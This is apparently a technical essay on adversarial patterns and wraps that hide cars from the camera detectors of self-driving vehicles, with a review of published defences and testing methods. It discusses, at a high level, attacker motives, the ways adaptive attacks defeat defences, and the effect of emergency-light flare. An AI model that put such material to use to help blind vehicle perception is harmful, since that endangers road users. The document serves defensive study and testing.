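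Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu combine cameras with lidar. The argument for doing so, as Cao and colleagues describe it, is that each sensor covers weaknesses of the others. Mobileye's separate camera and radar-lidar subsystems should keep β low as long as the camera can't overrule the radar-lidar subsystem in the final decision.

With a patterned car, the conflict between sensors is the only sign that something is wrong. The camera software reports an empty lane while the lidar measures a solid object at bumper height. A vehicle without lidar or radar avoids this conflict only because it never receives the correct measurement. Musk's argument does have some force in ordinary traffic, because each extra sensor that can trigger braking on its own adds false braking. Khan and colleagues also warn that the logic that reconciles the sensors can itself be attacked.

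A camera-only vehicle also estimates occupancy, depth and motion, and these estimates may well reveal a car that its detector misses. But they all use the same camera images, so β is likely to be higher than between a camera and a separate lidar, and nobody outside the companies can measure it. In a supervised car, an attentive driver partly makes up for this. An unsupervised camera-only vehicle has no driver as a backup, so its maker would have to show either that these checks fail independently or that cars with adversarial patterns are too rare to matter.

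## How likely such a car is in ordinary traffic

Few people who want to cause a crash would bother to compute a pattern for it. The people with the best reason to drive a patterned car want to avoid being recorded by surveillance cameras, and they may never have thought about how the pattern affects a self-driving car behind them. How often hidden cars appear in traffic probably depends mostly on how popular such privacy wraps become and whether they work.

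### Who would put a pattern on a car

The table compares four people who might put such stickers on a car. The costs are rough estimates for printing and fitting the stickers, and leave out the work of computing a pattern.

| Person | Cost | Skill | Risk to that person | Who could get hurt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner avoiding surveillance | A few thousand dollars for a full wrap | Little, if someone sells the wrap | High, because the owner rides in the hidden car | The owner, passengers and people in the vehicle behind |
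| Saboteur marking someone else's parked car or trailer | Tens of dollars for stickers | A lot, because a small pattern has to work on an unknown detector | Small, apart from arrest | Strangers |
| Fraudster staging a crash | Tens of dollars to a few thousand, plus a car | A lot, because the crash has to happen and stay mild | High, from both injury and prosecution | The fraudster and people in the other vehicle |
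| Prankster | Tens of dollars | Little, to copy a published pattern | Small, unless the prankster drives the car | Strangers or friends |

The American research institute SwRI, which has made adversarial patterns, warns that malicious parties could place them near roads. But a saboteur who sticks one on somebody else's vehicle has little control over what happens next. A car parked at the kerb is seldom in anyone's path. A trailer travels in the lane, and its flat back avoids most of the problems a curved car body poses. However, it becomes a serious hazard only if it stops or slows in front of a vehicle with a susceptible detector, and its owner may notice the sticker and peel it off.

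Fraud looks even less likely. Staged crashes usually depend on two drivers giving different accounts, but a self-driving vehicle keeps sensor recordings, and the pattern would stay on the fraudster's car as evidence. The fraudster would also have to sit in that car without knowing whether the vehicle behind will hit it at 10 km/h or 60 km/h.

A prankster can copy a published pattern, but researchers designed many of these patterns to fool old detectors, and developers can add them to their training data. Hiding a car also has no visible effect unless there is a crash, so a prankster who wants to watch a robotaxi make a mistake would probably try to make it brake for an object that isn't there.

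The owner who wants privacy differs from the other three in driving the patterned car through ordinary traffic every day.

### The wrapped Yaris

Bill Swearingen's project, noRecognition, is the clearest example of the privacy motive. TechSpot reported that he had felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras could track the people there. On 7 August 2026, he and the YouTube car channel Donut Media drove a wrapped 2009 Toyota Yaris past a Flock Safety camera at DEF CON. Police across the United States use Flock's cameras to read number plates. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reports the company's claim that the cameras can also identify a car by its make, model, colour and details such as roof racks and decals. The camera filmed the Yaris, but its software apparently did not classify it as a car. Swearingen called the pattern effective, though *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley,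 2026) adds that he had found the wheels a challenge.

The video that Donut Media released around the start of September, described in Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras*, was less encouraging for him. Without the wrap, the software detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence, and Swearingen said the camera saves no photo below 75%. With the body wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team had covered the windows too. Carscoops' explanation is that Flock's cameras also respond to features such as the wheels and the car's heat.

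Donut Media had promised footage of the DEF CON demonstration, so the video may show the same tests. If it does, the success in August depended on covered windows, which the August reports do not mention.

The covered windows also make it hard to tell how much the pattern contributed. A detector can use windows to recognise a car, so plain black film over the glass might also have lowered the score. To isolate the pattern's effect in its clothing tests, noRecognition compares each patterned garment with a solid black one of the same area and counts only the difference, according to a personal blog, hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026). Carscoops describes no such control for the Yaris.

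Swearingen's 31.7 million tests are also weaker evidence than they may seem. The project ran them in software, with simulated printing and filming and full access to the detectors, according to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*. Against a detector extracted from a real camera, the project's best published result was 148 misses in 240 cases, or 61.7%. Of the eleven test models that hamradio.my lists, five detect people, four detect faces and two recognise individual faces, so none detects vehicles. TechSpot says the eleven include software used in systems associated with Flock's plate readers, so hamradio.my's list may be wrong. If it is right, the tests provide almost no evidence about cars, and the case for the wrap rests on a few passes in front of one camera. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, noted after the demonstration that nobody had published an independent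 audit or the raw logs.

### Why one roadside camera is a weak guide

A plate reader can use a threshold as high as 75%, because missing a car means only losing a record. The developer of a driving system has good reason to accept weaker detections. A car that scores 70% would not trigger the Flock camera, but a driving system with a threshold of 50% would still detect it. This comparison is rough, because scores from different networks don't measure quite the same thing. But noRecognition itself uses a much stricter criterion for clothing. According to Assodigitale, the score has to fall below 0.25 for the software to ignore the wearer. Carscoops gives no score for the Yaris with covered windows, so it could have been anything below 75%.

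Covering the side windows would also do little to hide the Yaris from a vehicle behind it, whose camera would mostly show the back of the car. The Yaris had to stay undetected only while it passed the camera, whereas a following vehicle may have it in view for minutes and may also have lidar or radar.

A car in traffic would also need a single pattern that works across many models at once. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he was still looking for one (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026).

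The test is equally weak evidence that the wrap is harmless. Flock's camera detected the Yaris when its windows were clear, but another detector may rely less on wheels and glass and more on the surface of the body. Someone would have to test the Yaris with a driving system to find out.

### Whether privacy wraps will spread

Many Americans want to avoid these cameras. Cybernews' *YouTuber's spray-paint drone demo takes aim at Flock surveillance* (2026) reports that residents have marked more than 140,000 camera locations on a shared map. It also cites the group Secure Justice, which counts 2,014 cities and towns that have cancelled Flock contracts since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. The cameras' errors add to the anger. A Los Angeles police audit found that 32% of the cars Flock's cameras had flagged as stolen were false alarms, according to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras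 And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026). Cluley mentions that police have stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint after incorrect matches.

Swearingen's crowdfunding campaign raised more than $40,000 against a target of $5,000, but that does not establish demand for vehicle wraps. The campaign sells clothing, stickers and patches in runs of 50, though he has said that vehicle skins could follow. A wrap for a whole car costs far more than a T-shirt and makes the car very easy for people to recognise. It could also make the car easier to find in Flock's system, which can search by decals and other visible details, if even one camera on the owner's route detects it.

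Owners have cheaper ways to evade plate-reading cameras. The journalist Benn Jordan has shown a clear sticker that leaves a number plate readable to people but confuses the software that reads it. Others use plate sprays, though commenters quoted in Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic* insist that these don't work. Such methods hide only the plate number and leave the car as easy to detect as before, so they create no hazard for the vehicle behind.

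The law, however, may give owners a reason to choose a method that might also hide their cars from self-driving vehicles. Obscuring a plate is illegal, as Cluley points out, so noRecognition leaves the plate clear and puts its pattern on the bodywork. He considers it an open question whether a wrap designed to fool surveillance software could itself become an offence.

Czech rules, for example, contain no direct ban on an adversarial wrap, according to Centrum.cz. The owner has to register a change of colour within ten days and keep the plate uncovered and legible. If film extends onto the glass, the windscreen must still let through 75% of the light and the front side windows 70%, and the penalties go as far as a ban on driving the car any further. The film manufacturer 3M does not support putting its perforated window film where it would obstruct the driver's view or where local law prohibits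 it.

A Yaris with opaque film on its front side windows would therefore break Czech law, and rules elsewhere also tend to protect the driver's view. A road-legal version would need clear glass at the front, so it would look more like the version the camera detected. It is unclear whether covering only the rear windows would have been enough to hide the car. The window rules also do little to restrict coverings on trailers and panel vans, which can have large areas of bodywork and no glass at the back.

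A ban on patterns that look suspicious would cover many harmless vehicles. Carmakers camouflage prototypes before testing them on public roads, as a designer describes in The Autopian, and many vans carry loud advertising. Neither is likely to add much exposure to the hazard, because random designs had little effect compared with computed ones in the tests of thermal stickers and of end-to-end planners.

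Swearingen keeps his strongest noRecognition patterns offline so that surveillance companies can't train their software on them, and each buyer of the clothing gets a different pattern. If he or anyone else sold vehicle wraps the same way, carmakers could not get the strongest patterns for their own tests, and no single design would represent them all.

Surveillance may also move from pole-mounted cameras to dashcams. Cluley reports that Flock proposed to use 350,000 dashcams in Uber and Lyft cars to scan vehicles nationwide. A dashcam has nearly the same view of the car ahead as a driving system's forward camera. Privacy patterns designed to defeat dashcams would therefore be better suited to hiding a car from the vehicle behind it than patterns designed for pole-mounted cameras, even if their designers had no interest in driving systems.

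### Simpler ways to cause a crash

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that researchers often assume an attacker would choose a subtle computed change over something much easier. In one of their examples, someone who wants vehicles to run a stop sign can knock it down or cover it instead of altering it.

The objection is stronger for cars. Someone willing to hurt strangers can leave an unlit car across a dark road. This endangers human drivers as well as automated vehicles and requires no knowledge of their detectors. Even an attacker who specifically wanted to fool cameras would not need to compute a pattern. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) found in *PaniCar* that flashing emergency lights, which anyone can buy online, disrupt several common detectors, and they note that attackers could use them deliberately.

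Stickers are cheap, but so are the alternatives, and a few small stickers are less likely to hide a car than an expensive full wrap.

An attacker might choose a patterned wrap over abandoning a car across a lane because the wrap is easier to explain as decoration. If privacy wraps became common, the attacker could also claim to have wanted only to avoid surveillance. That excuse would last until investigators tested the pattern on a detector.

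One pattern could also fool many vehicles. A designer can print the same file for a thousand cars, and vehicles from one maker often run the same software, so whatever fools one may fool the rest. A failure repeated across vehicles without any adversarial pattern in Phoenix in December 2023, when two Waymo robotaxis hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other as a tow truck pulled it backwards and at an angle. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, so the error was in prediction, not detection. Neither collision injured anyone. Waymo updated its fleet by mid-January 2024 and filed a recall covering 444 vehicles in February. The failure repeated because the vehicles shared software, but for the same reason Waymo could correct them all with one update. An update could also stop a pattern from fooling more vehicles, provided that someone identifies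 the cause.

The objection does not apply to unintended harm. Gilmer and colleagues ask why an attacker would choose a difficult method when easy ones exist, but the owner of a privacy wrap is not trying to cause crashes. For that owner, the pattern is the simplest available way to get privacy. Exposure estimates that consider only malicious attackers would leave out such owners.

### Vehicles missed without an attacker

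Driving systems already have trouble with some vehicles that carry no adversarial pattern. Feldman and colleagues began with 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. They put flashing lights on a Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. With the lights off, detectors identified the car with more than 90% confidence. With the lights on, the confidence scores of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD fluctuated and at times fell below 40%. In one pair of frames, SSD's score was 98% with the lights off and 3% with them on.

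The cause appears to be flare, light that scatters inside the lens and changes the car's colours in the image. Two observations support this. In a test with blue lights, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate as the lights flashed. The effect was also worst in the dark. In videos taken from 5 m away as daylight faded, Faster R-CNN's lowest score fell from 0.95 in the brightest conditions to 0.59 in complete darkness.

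The type of light also made a large difference. With a set of blue lights, Faster R-CNN still gave the car a score of at least 0.9 in about 90% of frames, but with a set of red and blue lights, a fifth of its scores were below 0.4.

Feldman and colleagues also ran three trackers on the detections and concluded that tracking does not compensate for the losses. This is the least certain of their findings for driving systems. Their plots show the confidence score, which a tracker does not have to raise to keep a car on its list. At 1.3 flashes a second, that score recovers about every 0.8 s, so a tracker that retains a lost car for 2 or 3 s should keep it through the dips once it has confirmed the car. A vehicle approaching at speed could still confirm the car too late.

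It is also unclear whether flare contributed to the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues used Tesla's camera but had no access to its detector. They note that investigators had identified driver distraction as a primary cause, while the technical causes remained undisclosed. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the controls that keep drivers attentive. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, widened its investigation beyond emergency vehicles and closed it in April 2024 after analysing 467 crashes. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit another vehicle or an obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This count doesn't show how often the camera missed a car, which could be anywhere from a few of the 211 crashes to nearly all of them.

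There is not even a rough count for adversarial patterns. The coverage of the Yaris mentions no crash caused by one, and it is unclear whether any has happened. An absence of known cases would be only modest evidence that none has occurred, because a Tesla that ran into a patterned car would look like another case of a distracted driver. An investigator would need the detector's output from the seconds before impact to find out more. But a loud wrap would stand out in photographs, so a long series of such crashes would be hard to overlook.

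At present, accidental misses almost certainly matter more than those caused by adversarial patterns. Emergency vehicles stop in live lanes every day, often at night and with people on foot around them. A maker that has to choose should make its detector reliable around flashing lights before making it resist privacy wraps.

Some defences work against both adversarial patterns and ordinary detection failures. A lidar that can trigger braking for any solid object in the lane will stop the vehicle for a fire engine or a Yaris wrapped in an adversarial pattern, whatever the camera software reports. So will a supervising driver who is paying attention. The rarity of patterned cars is a weak argument against the expense of these defences, because the need to stop for fire engines already justifies it.

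Repairs to the detector itself are less likely to help against both flare and printed patterns. Feldman and colleagues built a repair that removes flare from the image, passes the result to a copy of the detector trained on pictures of emergency lights, and combines the copy's detections with those of the original. On YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, it raised the average confidence in cars by 0.20 and the lower end of the confidence range by 0.33. A printed pattern contains no flare to remove, so this repair would probably do little against it.

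The responses to their findings give a practical reason to consider the two problems together. NHTSA acknowledged that some driver-assistance systems had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights. Tesla said that adversarial modifications to the environment were outside its bug bounty program, which pays people who report security flaws. Yet emergency lights are ordinary equipment, and a detector that fails near them has a safety problem whether or not anyone exploits it. A privacy wrap could also go unaddressed if the security team considers it outside its program and the safety team considers it an attack.

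A detector repaired to handle emergency lights should keep working, because the lights will flash in much the same way next year. A repair against adversarial patterns may not last, because a designer with access to the repaired detector can test it and compute a new pattern against it.

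## Making the camera's detector harder to fool

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Many defences that work well against existing patterns fail against adaptive attacks.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* sorts attacks by how much of an object's surface they alter, from faint changes to local patches to changes in the whole appearance. Most defences target patches, but a wrap changes a vehicle's whole appearance. The best recent tests also used pictures of people instead of cars. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defences but left patterns printed on cars to future work.

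### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training includes the attack in the detector's training. In its general form, the developer looks for the network weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a training image, *y* the correct boxes, δ a change to the image within set limits, and *L* the detector's error. The inner step searches for the change that increases the error most. The outer step adjusts the detector's weights to reduce the error under that change, and training alternates between the two steps.

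*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to patterns that cover most of an object. For each object in a training image, the software has a 50% chance of placing a square patch at a random position near the object's centre. It divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and selects the 32 where a change of colour would most increase the detector's error. It alters those squares by up to a quarter of the brightness range, and every pixel in the image by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. The software uses each calculation both to update the detector's weights and to improve the next attack, so training takes about as long as usual.

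The table gives average precision (AP) for one detector, Faster R-CNN, at finding people. Li and colleagues computed every attack with full knowledge of the defence. The three masking defences try to remove the pattern before detection.

| Defence | No attack | Patch | Repeating pattern on clothes | Camouflage on clothes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.962 | 0.373 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| SAC (masking) | 0.962 | 0.571 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
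| Jedi (masking) | 0.923 | 0.644 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| NAPGuard (masking) | 0.961 | 0.470 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| Adversarial training with faint changes only | 0.959 | 0.561 | 0.305 | 0.396 |
| PBCAT | 0.954 | 0.776 | 0.602 | 0.564 |

Clothing that covers most of the body is the closest available stand-in for a wrapped car, and only adversarial training had much effect against it. How much it helped depended on the detector. Against the same repeating pattern, FCOS trained with PBCAT reached an AP of 0.551, while DN-DETR reached only 0.168. The clothing in these tests was computer-rendered. Li and colleagues also ran the defended detector on four videos of real people in patterned clothes, and it found them in most frames.

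Training on patches alone gave an AP of only 0.016 against the repeating pattern, so the faint changes to the whole image are essential. Doubling the width of the training patches in one version lowered the AP from 0.508 to 0.246, perhaps because a large patch covers too much of the object for the network to learn from it. Training on images of fully wrapped cars might run into the same problem.

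There is less evidence for objects other than people. On the COCO photographs, which show 80 kinds of object, including cars, PBCAT's average AP was 0.378 when every object carried a computed patch covering only 1% to 5% of the box around it. That score was about 0.06 higher than the earlier method's, but it suggests that a determined attacker could still hide many objects.

PBCAT is more likely to work against a privacy wrap, whose designer doesn't know the carmaker's detector. Li and colleagues tried two patch attacks computed against other detectors, and these had almost no effect after PBCAT training. The training also needs no examples of the patterns used in an attack, so a carmaker could use it even though Swearingen keeps his strongest designs offline. It adds no computing in the vehicle because it changes only the network's weights.

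### Finding and masking the pattern

A masking defence searches the camera image for suspicious regions, paints over or smooths them, and passes the altered image to the ordinary detector. LGS looks for unusually sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. SAC and NAPGuard use a second network trained on examples of patches, while NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that don't resemble ordinary images.

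Zheng and colleagues tested nine such defences with 94 kinds of patch on 11 detectors. Without a defence, the average AP for detecting people was 0.307. NutNet raised it to 0.765, and PAD and NAPGuard did almost as well. NutNet was also among the fastest. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, during which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels more than 800 m.

These defences do worse against patches unlike those they trained on. Against one unfamiliar patch, SAC's AP was only 0.042. Retraining SAC on a wider variety of patches, still excluding that one, raised its AP to 0.713. The same retraining raised the AP of another defence, Ad-YOLO, only from 0.183 to 0.224.

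Masking can also hide real objects. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, PAD found and removed them but often masked people too, so the detector missed those people. On the road, if a defence masked a van because of its bright advertising, the detector could miss the van, just as it could if the van carried an adversarial sticker.

Adaptive attacks are a bigger problem. On Faster R-CNN, NAPGuard averaged an AP of 0.858 in Zheng and colleagues' main test, which used patches made without regard to the defence. It scored 0.470 in Li and colleagues' adaptive test. The two tests used different patches and pictures, so the comparison is rough, but the adaptive figure is the safer one to rely on.

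Zheng and colleagues found that PAD, a masking defence, was relatively robust to an adaptive attack. Li and colleagues broke all ten defences they tested that didn't use adversarial training, but they didn't test PAD, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result to its large segmentation network, which makes it hard to calculate how a change to the patch would affect the outcome. This is a weak basis for a safety claim, because an attacker can approximate that calculation or use trial and error. The argument for Jedi is stronger. It looks for the high density of detail that patches typically need, so a patch that avoids detection also tends to lose its effect, but Jedi still failed against the patterned clothes.

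None of those ten defences achieved an AP above 0.06 against either clothing pattern. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports a similar failure in the physical world. Even a perfect mask would help little on a wrapped car, because it would remove nearly all the bodywork and leave the detector with only wheels, glass and a car-shaped blank. A maker could instead have the car slow down when it detects a large suspicious region in the lane. That response would depend on how well the software locates the pattern. NAPGuard located patterns best in Zheng and colleagues' tests, but those used patches on people, not patterns that cover a whole vehicle.

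### Proving that a small sticker cannot work

A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern within stated limits can defeat it, however its designer computed it. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, achieved this for some objects with an ordinary detector and many partly blacked-out copies of each image. The method has three steps:

1. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced. For each line, it makes one copy with everything on one side blacked out and another with the other side blacked out, for a total of 120 copies.
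2. The detector examines the original image and all the copies.
3. If a box from the original covers more than 60% of a box from a copy, the software discards the copy's box as a duplicate. It merges the remaining boxes that overlap heavily and adds them to the result.

If the blacked-out side contains the whole sticker, the sticker can't affect what the detector finds on the other side.

Suppose an image is 1,240 pixels wide, so the vertical lines are 40 pixels apart, and a car extends from pixel 480 to pixel 720. A sticker 60 pixels wide covers the middle of the car, from 570 to 630. Blacking out everything left of the line at 640 removes the sticker and leaves the right-hand third of the car. Blacking out everything right of the line at 560 leaves the left-hand third. Wherever the sticker is, blacking out one side of at least one vertical line removes it and leaves at least a third of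 the car. If the detector recognises the car in at least one sticker-free copy for every sticker position, no sticker of that width can hide the car in all the copies.

The attacker has one other option, which is to create a false box in the original image so that step 3 discards the correct one. The proof limits this too. Let *g* be the true box around the car and *b* the box the detector draws on the copy. The final result then contains a box with the right label that covers more than this share of the car:

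$$\frac{0.6\,|b|-|b\setminus g|}{|g|}$$

The vertical bars denote area, and *b* \ *g* is the part of *b* outside the car. If *b* fits the visible third exactly, any box that displaces it must cover at least 0.6 × ⅓ = 20% of the car, which may be enough for the self-driving vehicle to brake.

Now suppose a wrap covers the car from pixel 480 to pixel 720. Any mask that removes the whole wrap also removes the car. Unpatterned windows and wheels don't help, because a straight cut can't remove the patterned panels without removing them too. Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that cover the whole object, so their proof doesn't guarantee that the detector will find a fully wrapped car, although it may.

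Several small stickers are also hard to defend against. To remove two, the software must combine masks in pairs, which turns 40 masks into about 800 combinations. In a trial on 200 images with two stickers, each half the usual size, Xiang and colleagues certified only 5.1% of objects when stickers could be on the object itself.

They also tested on KITTI, a set of driving images with cars, pedestrians and cyclists, using one sticker that covered 1% of the image. With the detector YOLOR, they could certify 82.3% of objects if the sticker was far from the object, 48.9% if it was close, and 10.3% if it could be on the object, as it would be on a hidden car. AP without an attack fell only from 0.932 to 0.929.

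The 10.3% may be too low for small stickers on distant cars. A square sticker covering 1% of a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel image is 144 pixels wide, while the car 78 m away in the earlier example is 46 pixels wide. A real sticker would look smaller as the car got farther away. But 30 vertical lines would be 62 pixels apart, so at most one could cross the car. That leaves few ways to remove the sticker while keeping enough of the car, so the proof would often fail at motorway braking distances.

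ObjectSeeker needs a lot of computing because it runs the detector 121 times per image instead of once. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames a second by using 10 lines in each direction, smaller images and eight graphics processors. Despite its guarantee, ObjectSeeker scored lower than NutNet in Zheng and colleagues' test with one ordinary patch on YOLOv3, with an AP of 0.69 against 0.87. But a new attack could lower NutNet's score to any level, while no single sticker within the limits can hide an object that ObjectSeeker has certified.

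Their certificate requires the true position of each object, so a maker can calculate it for a test set but not for images from a vehicle on the road. *MRCert* (2026) proposes a masking method that can certify images after deployment, even if they already contain a patch. Other methods guarantee a warning instead of a correct answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends such guarantees to images that the network labels wrongly, which earlier methods could not certify. Its method applies to image labels, so it would need further work to protect the boxes around cars.

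### Checking whether detections make sense

Consistency checks look for detections that contradict each other. PercepGuard (Man et al., 2023) tracks the box around an object and uses a second network to infer the object's class from how the box moves and changes size. If the detector labels an object a pedestrian but its box behaves like a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which an attack made the detector classify cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard reached an F1 score of 0.781, where 1 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms. That result comes from the developers of a competing defence, who reported 0.812 to 0.834 for their own. PercepGuard did much worse against an attack that only shifted the bounding boxes slightly, flagging 4 of 400 attacked scenes in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via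 LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024).

PercepGuard has no boxes to check if the detector has never found the car. Other methods that depend on earlier detections have the same limitation. In an example from *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a language model receives seven frames of perception data. The detector recognises a stop sign in the first three, then an attack changes the label to a speed limit. The model identifies the sudden change and slows the vehicle. An older lidar method, in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021), compares detected objects with those expected from earlier motion. Such checks could help when a previously detected car disappears, but not when a stopped car was never detected.

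*AD²* (2026) instead trains a classifier to find irregularities in the images, both between overlapping camera views and between successive frames, so it could in principle raise an alarm about a car that the detector has never found. If an attacker alters one camera's data, the views may no longer match. The classifier may still have trouble with a printed wrap, because the wrap is a real surface that appears in the right place in every view and grows normally as the vehicle approaches.

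If the detector first finds a stopped car when it is 40 m ahead, in a lane that the camera has seen clearly for several seconds, it probably missed the car earlier. At motorway speed, 40 m is too short a distance to avoid a crash, but a manufacturer could collect such cases from its fleet and look for patterns that cause them. To catch the car in time, the vehicle needs to compare the detector's output with a source that doesn't depend on it, such as an occupancy grid built from lidar.

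### The cost for ordinary cars

Almost every car a vehicle meets has no adversarial pattern, so even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary cars matters. PBCAT lowered AP on unattacked pictures of people by 0.008 and raised it on pictures with patches by 0.403. If AP were the share of objects found, the detector would miss fewer cars overall only if more than about one car in 50 had a pattern, and privacy wraps are far less common than that.

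However, counting misses this way undervalues the defence, because a tracker can still confirm a car despite a few scattered misses. In the earlier example at 100 km/h, if misses are independent from frame to frame, cutting a pattern's miss rate from 99% to 40% would raise the chance of confirming the stopped car in time from almost zero to 86%. A rise from 4% to 5% for ordinary cars would make almost no difference if the extra misses are scattered. If they are concentrated on dark or half-covered cars, the vehicle could miss some of those cars throughout its approach, so a maker has to examine which cars the retrained detector misses.

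Li and colleagues consider it an open question whether robustness to physical patterns necessarily reduces ordinary accuracy. It may not, since PBCAT raised average precision from 0.864 to 0.925 on the rendered people without adversarial clothes.

The main drawback of a defence that raises alarms is false alarms. Xiang and colleagues tested DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence that warns of an attack instead of correcting the result. With YOLOR, it gave false alerts on 0.2% of the KITTI images. At 20 frames a second, that would average one false alert every 25 seconds, far too often for emergency braking.

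### What a maker can claim

Li, Zheng, Xiang and their colleagues all tested their defences on images or recorded video, without a tracker, planner or brakes. The simulated OpenPilot drives described earlier included a closed driving loop but left the detector unchanged. The claims in the table therefore concern detection and do not show how many collisions a defence would prevent.

| Defence | Claim a maker could support with its own tests | Published tests used |
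| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | The detector finds patterned cars at a measured rate under the strongest attacks the testers could compute | Images, mainly of people, and four videos |
| Masking | The software removes certain known kinds of sticker, with a measured rate of wrongly masked objects | Images of people, including 540 frames with printed patches |
| Certified defence | No single sticker up to a stated size can hide a stated share of the objects in the test set | Images, including driving scenes |
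| Consistency checks | The software flags certain contradictions in the detections of objects it has already found | Recorded driving sequences for PercepGuard |

For a fully wrapped car, adversarial training is the only defense with promising measurements, but those were made on patterned clothes. To make a claim about wraps, a manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment with vehicles and its own detector, and compute new attacks after training.

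## Testing a driving system against hidden vehicles

A maker that has retrained its detector still doesn't know whether its vehicle will stop for a patterned car. Driving at wrapped cars on a test track would be the most direct test, but a full wrap costs a few thousand dollars and each run takes several minutes, while software can generate hundreds of patterns. It makes sense to start with cheaper, less realistic tests and use them to choose which patterns to test on the track.

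### Recorded images

The testers take the maker's recordings of approaches to stopped cars, add a pattern to the stopped car in every frame, and run the detector on the edited frames. They can test thousands of approaches this way and discard most patterns before printing any.

The usual version of this test needs some changes. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) is typical. It rendered a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, from eight elevation angles between level and 60° above, at every 2° around the car, which gives 1,440 views per distance. It then scored the detector by average precision. Six of the eight elevation angles are 10° or more above level, and a camera behind a windscreen would look down on the car that steeply only within about 4 m.

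A maker needs to process the frames in the order they occur during the approach and feed the detections into its actual tracker. The test then records the distance at which the tracker confirms the car, or that it never does.

Recorded images cannot show what happens after the vehicle reacts, because the recording continues at its original speed whatever the software does. A pattern added to the images may also lack the reflections and shadows that the real car had on that street.

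### Closed-loop simulation

A closed-loop simulator includes the vehicle's reaction. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a test platform built on CARLA that works at three levels. With software in the loop, the driving software runs on an ordinary computer and receives simulated sensor data. With hardware in the loop, it runs on the vehicle's own computer, so processing delays are real. With the vehicle in the loop, a real car responds to simulated traffic with its own brakes and tyres. The platform has ten published physical attacks, including the full-body camouflage FCA. One renderer draws the pattern and CARLA's own renderer draws the background, so the search for a pattern doesn't change the rest of the scene.

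Simulation lets testers measure impact speeds without crashing real vehicles and repeat an approach hundreds of times with small changes in speed, position and light. However, a detector trained on real streets may do badly on rendered images even when the car has no sticker, as YOLOv3 did in the simulator tests described earlier.

*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) deals with this by retraining its target networks, which merge several camera views into one overhead map, on 500 rendered samples. These were made with different settings from the 2,500 samples used to compute the camouflage and the 500 used to test it. Retraining makes the plain-car baseline more believable, but the network tested is then no longer the one in the vehicle. A maker that does the same should at least check that the retrained network confirms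 a plain car in simulation at about the same distance as the original does on a road.

Printed patterns are usually less effective than simulated ones. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) attributes this to training images that aren't photorealistic enough and to the lack of a proper method for applying a pattern to a car. Film stretches over a wheel arch, which distorts the pattern. Its gloss changes with the angle of the sun, and dirt covers the lower panels first. The camera's exposure control and image compression then alter the colours further.

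Testers can measure part of this gap cheaply by printing one door-sized panel, photographing it with the vehicle's own camera at noon, at dusk and under street lamps, and giving the simulator the measured colours. If the pattern no longer hides the vehicle in simulation, it isn't worth wrapping a car in it. The greater danger is that a maker could dismiss a pattern that failed only because the simulator rendered it badly, so testers should also track-test a few patterns that did poorly in simulation.

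### A soft car on a test track

Test laboratories already have a soft dummy car that vehicles can hit. It is about the size and shape of a small hatchback, with a printed cover over foam panels, and it sits on a flat platform that a vehicle can drive over. The international standard ISO 19206-3 specifies how the dummy should appear to cameras, radar and lidar. A manufacturer could print the adversarial pattern on a new cover and drive a vehicle at the dummy with the complete driving system running.

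A track test with the dummy includes real optics, real brakes and every sensor at once. But the dummy's windows and wheels are imitations, and Flock's camera seems to have recognised the wrapped Yaris partly by its real windows and wheels. The testers also have to compute a new pattern for the dummy's shape, because one computed for an Audi won't fit. A new cover could change the lidar or radar returns, which would make the pattern look more effective than it is. Before the first run, the testers should compare each sensor's data for the new cover with its data for the standard one.

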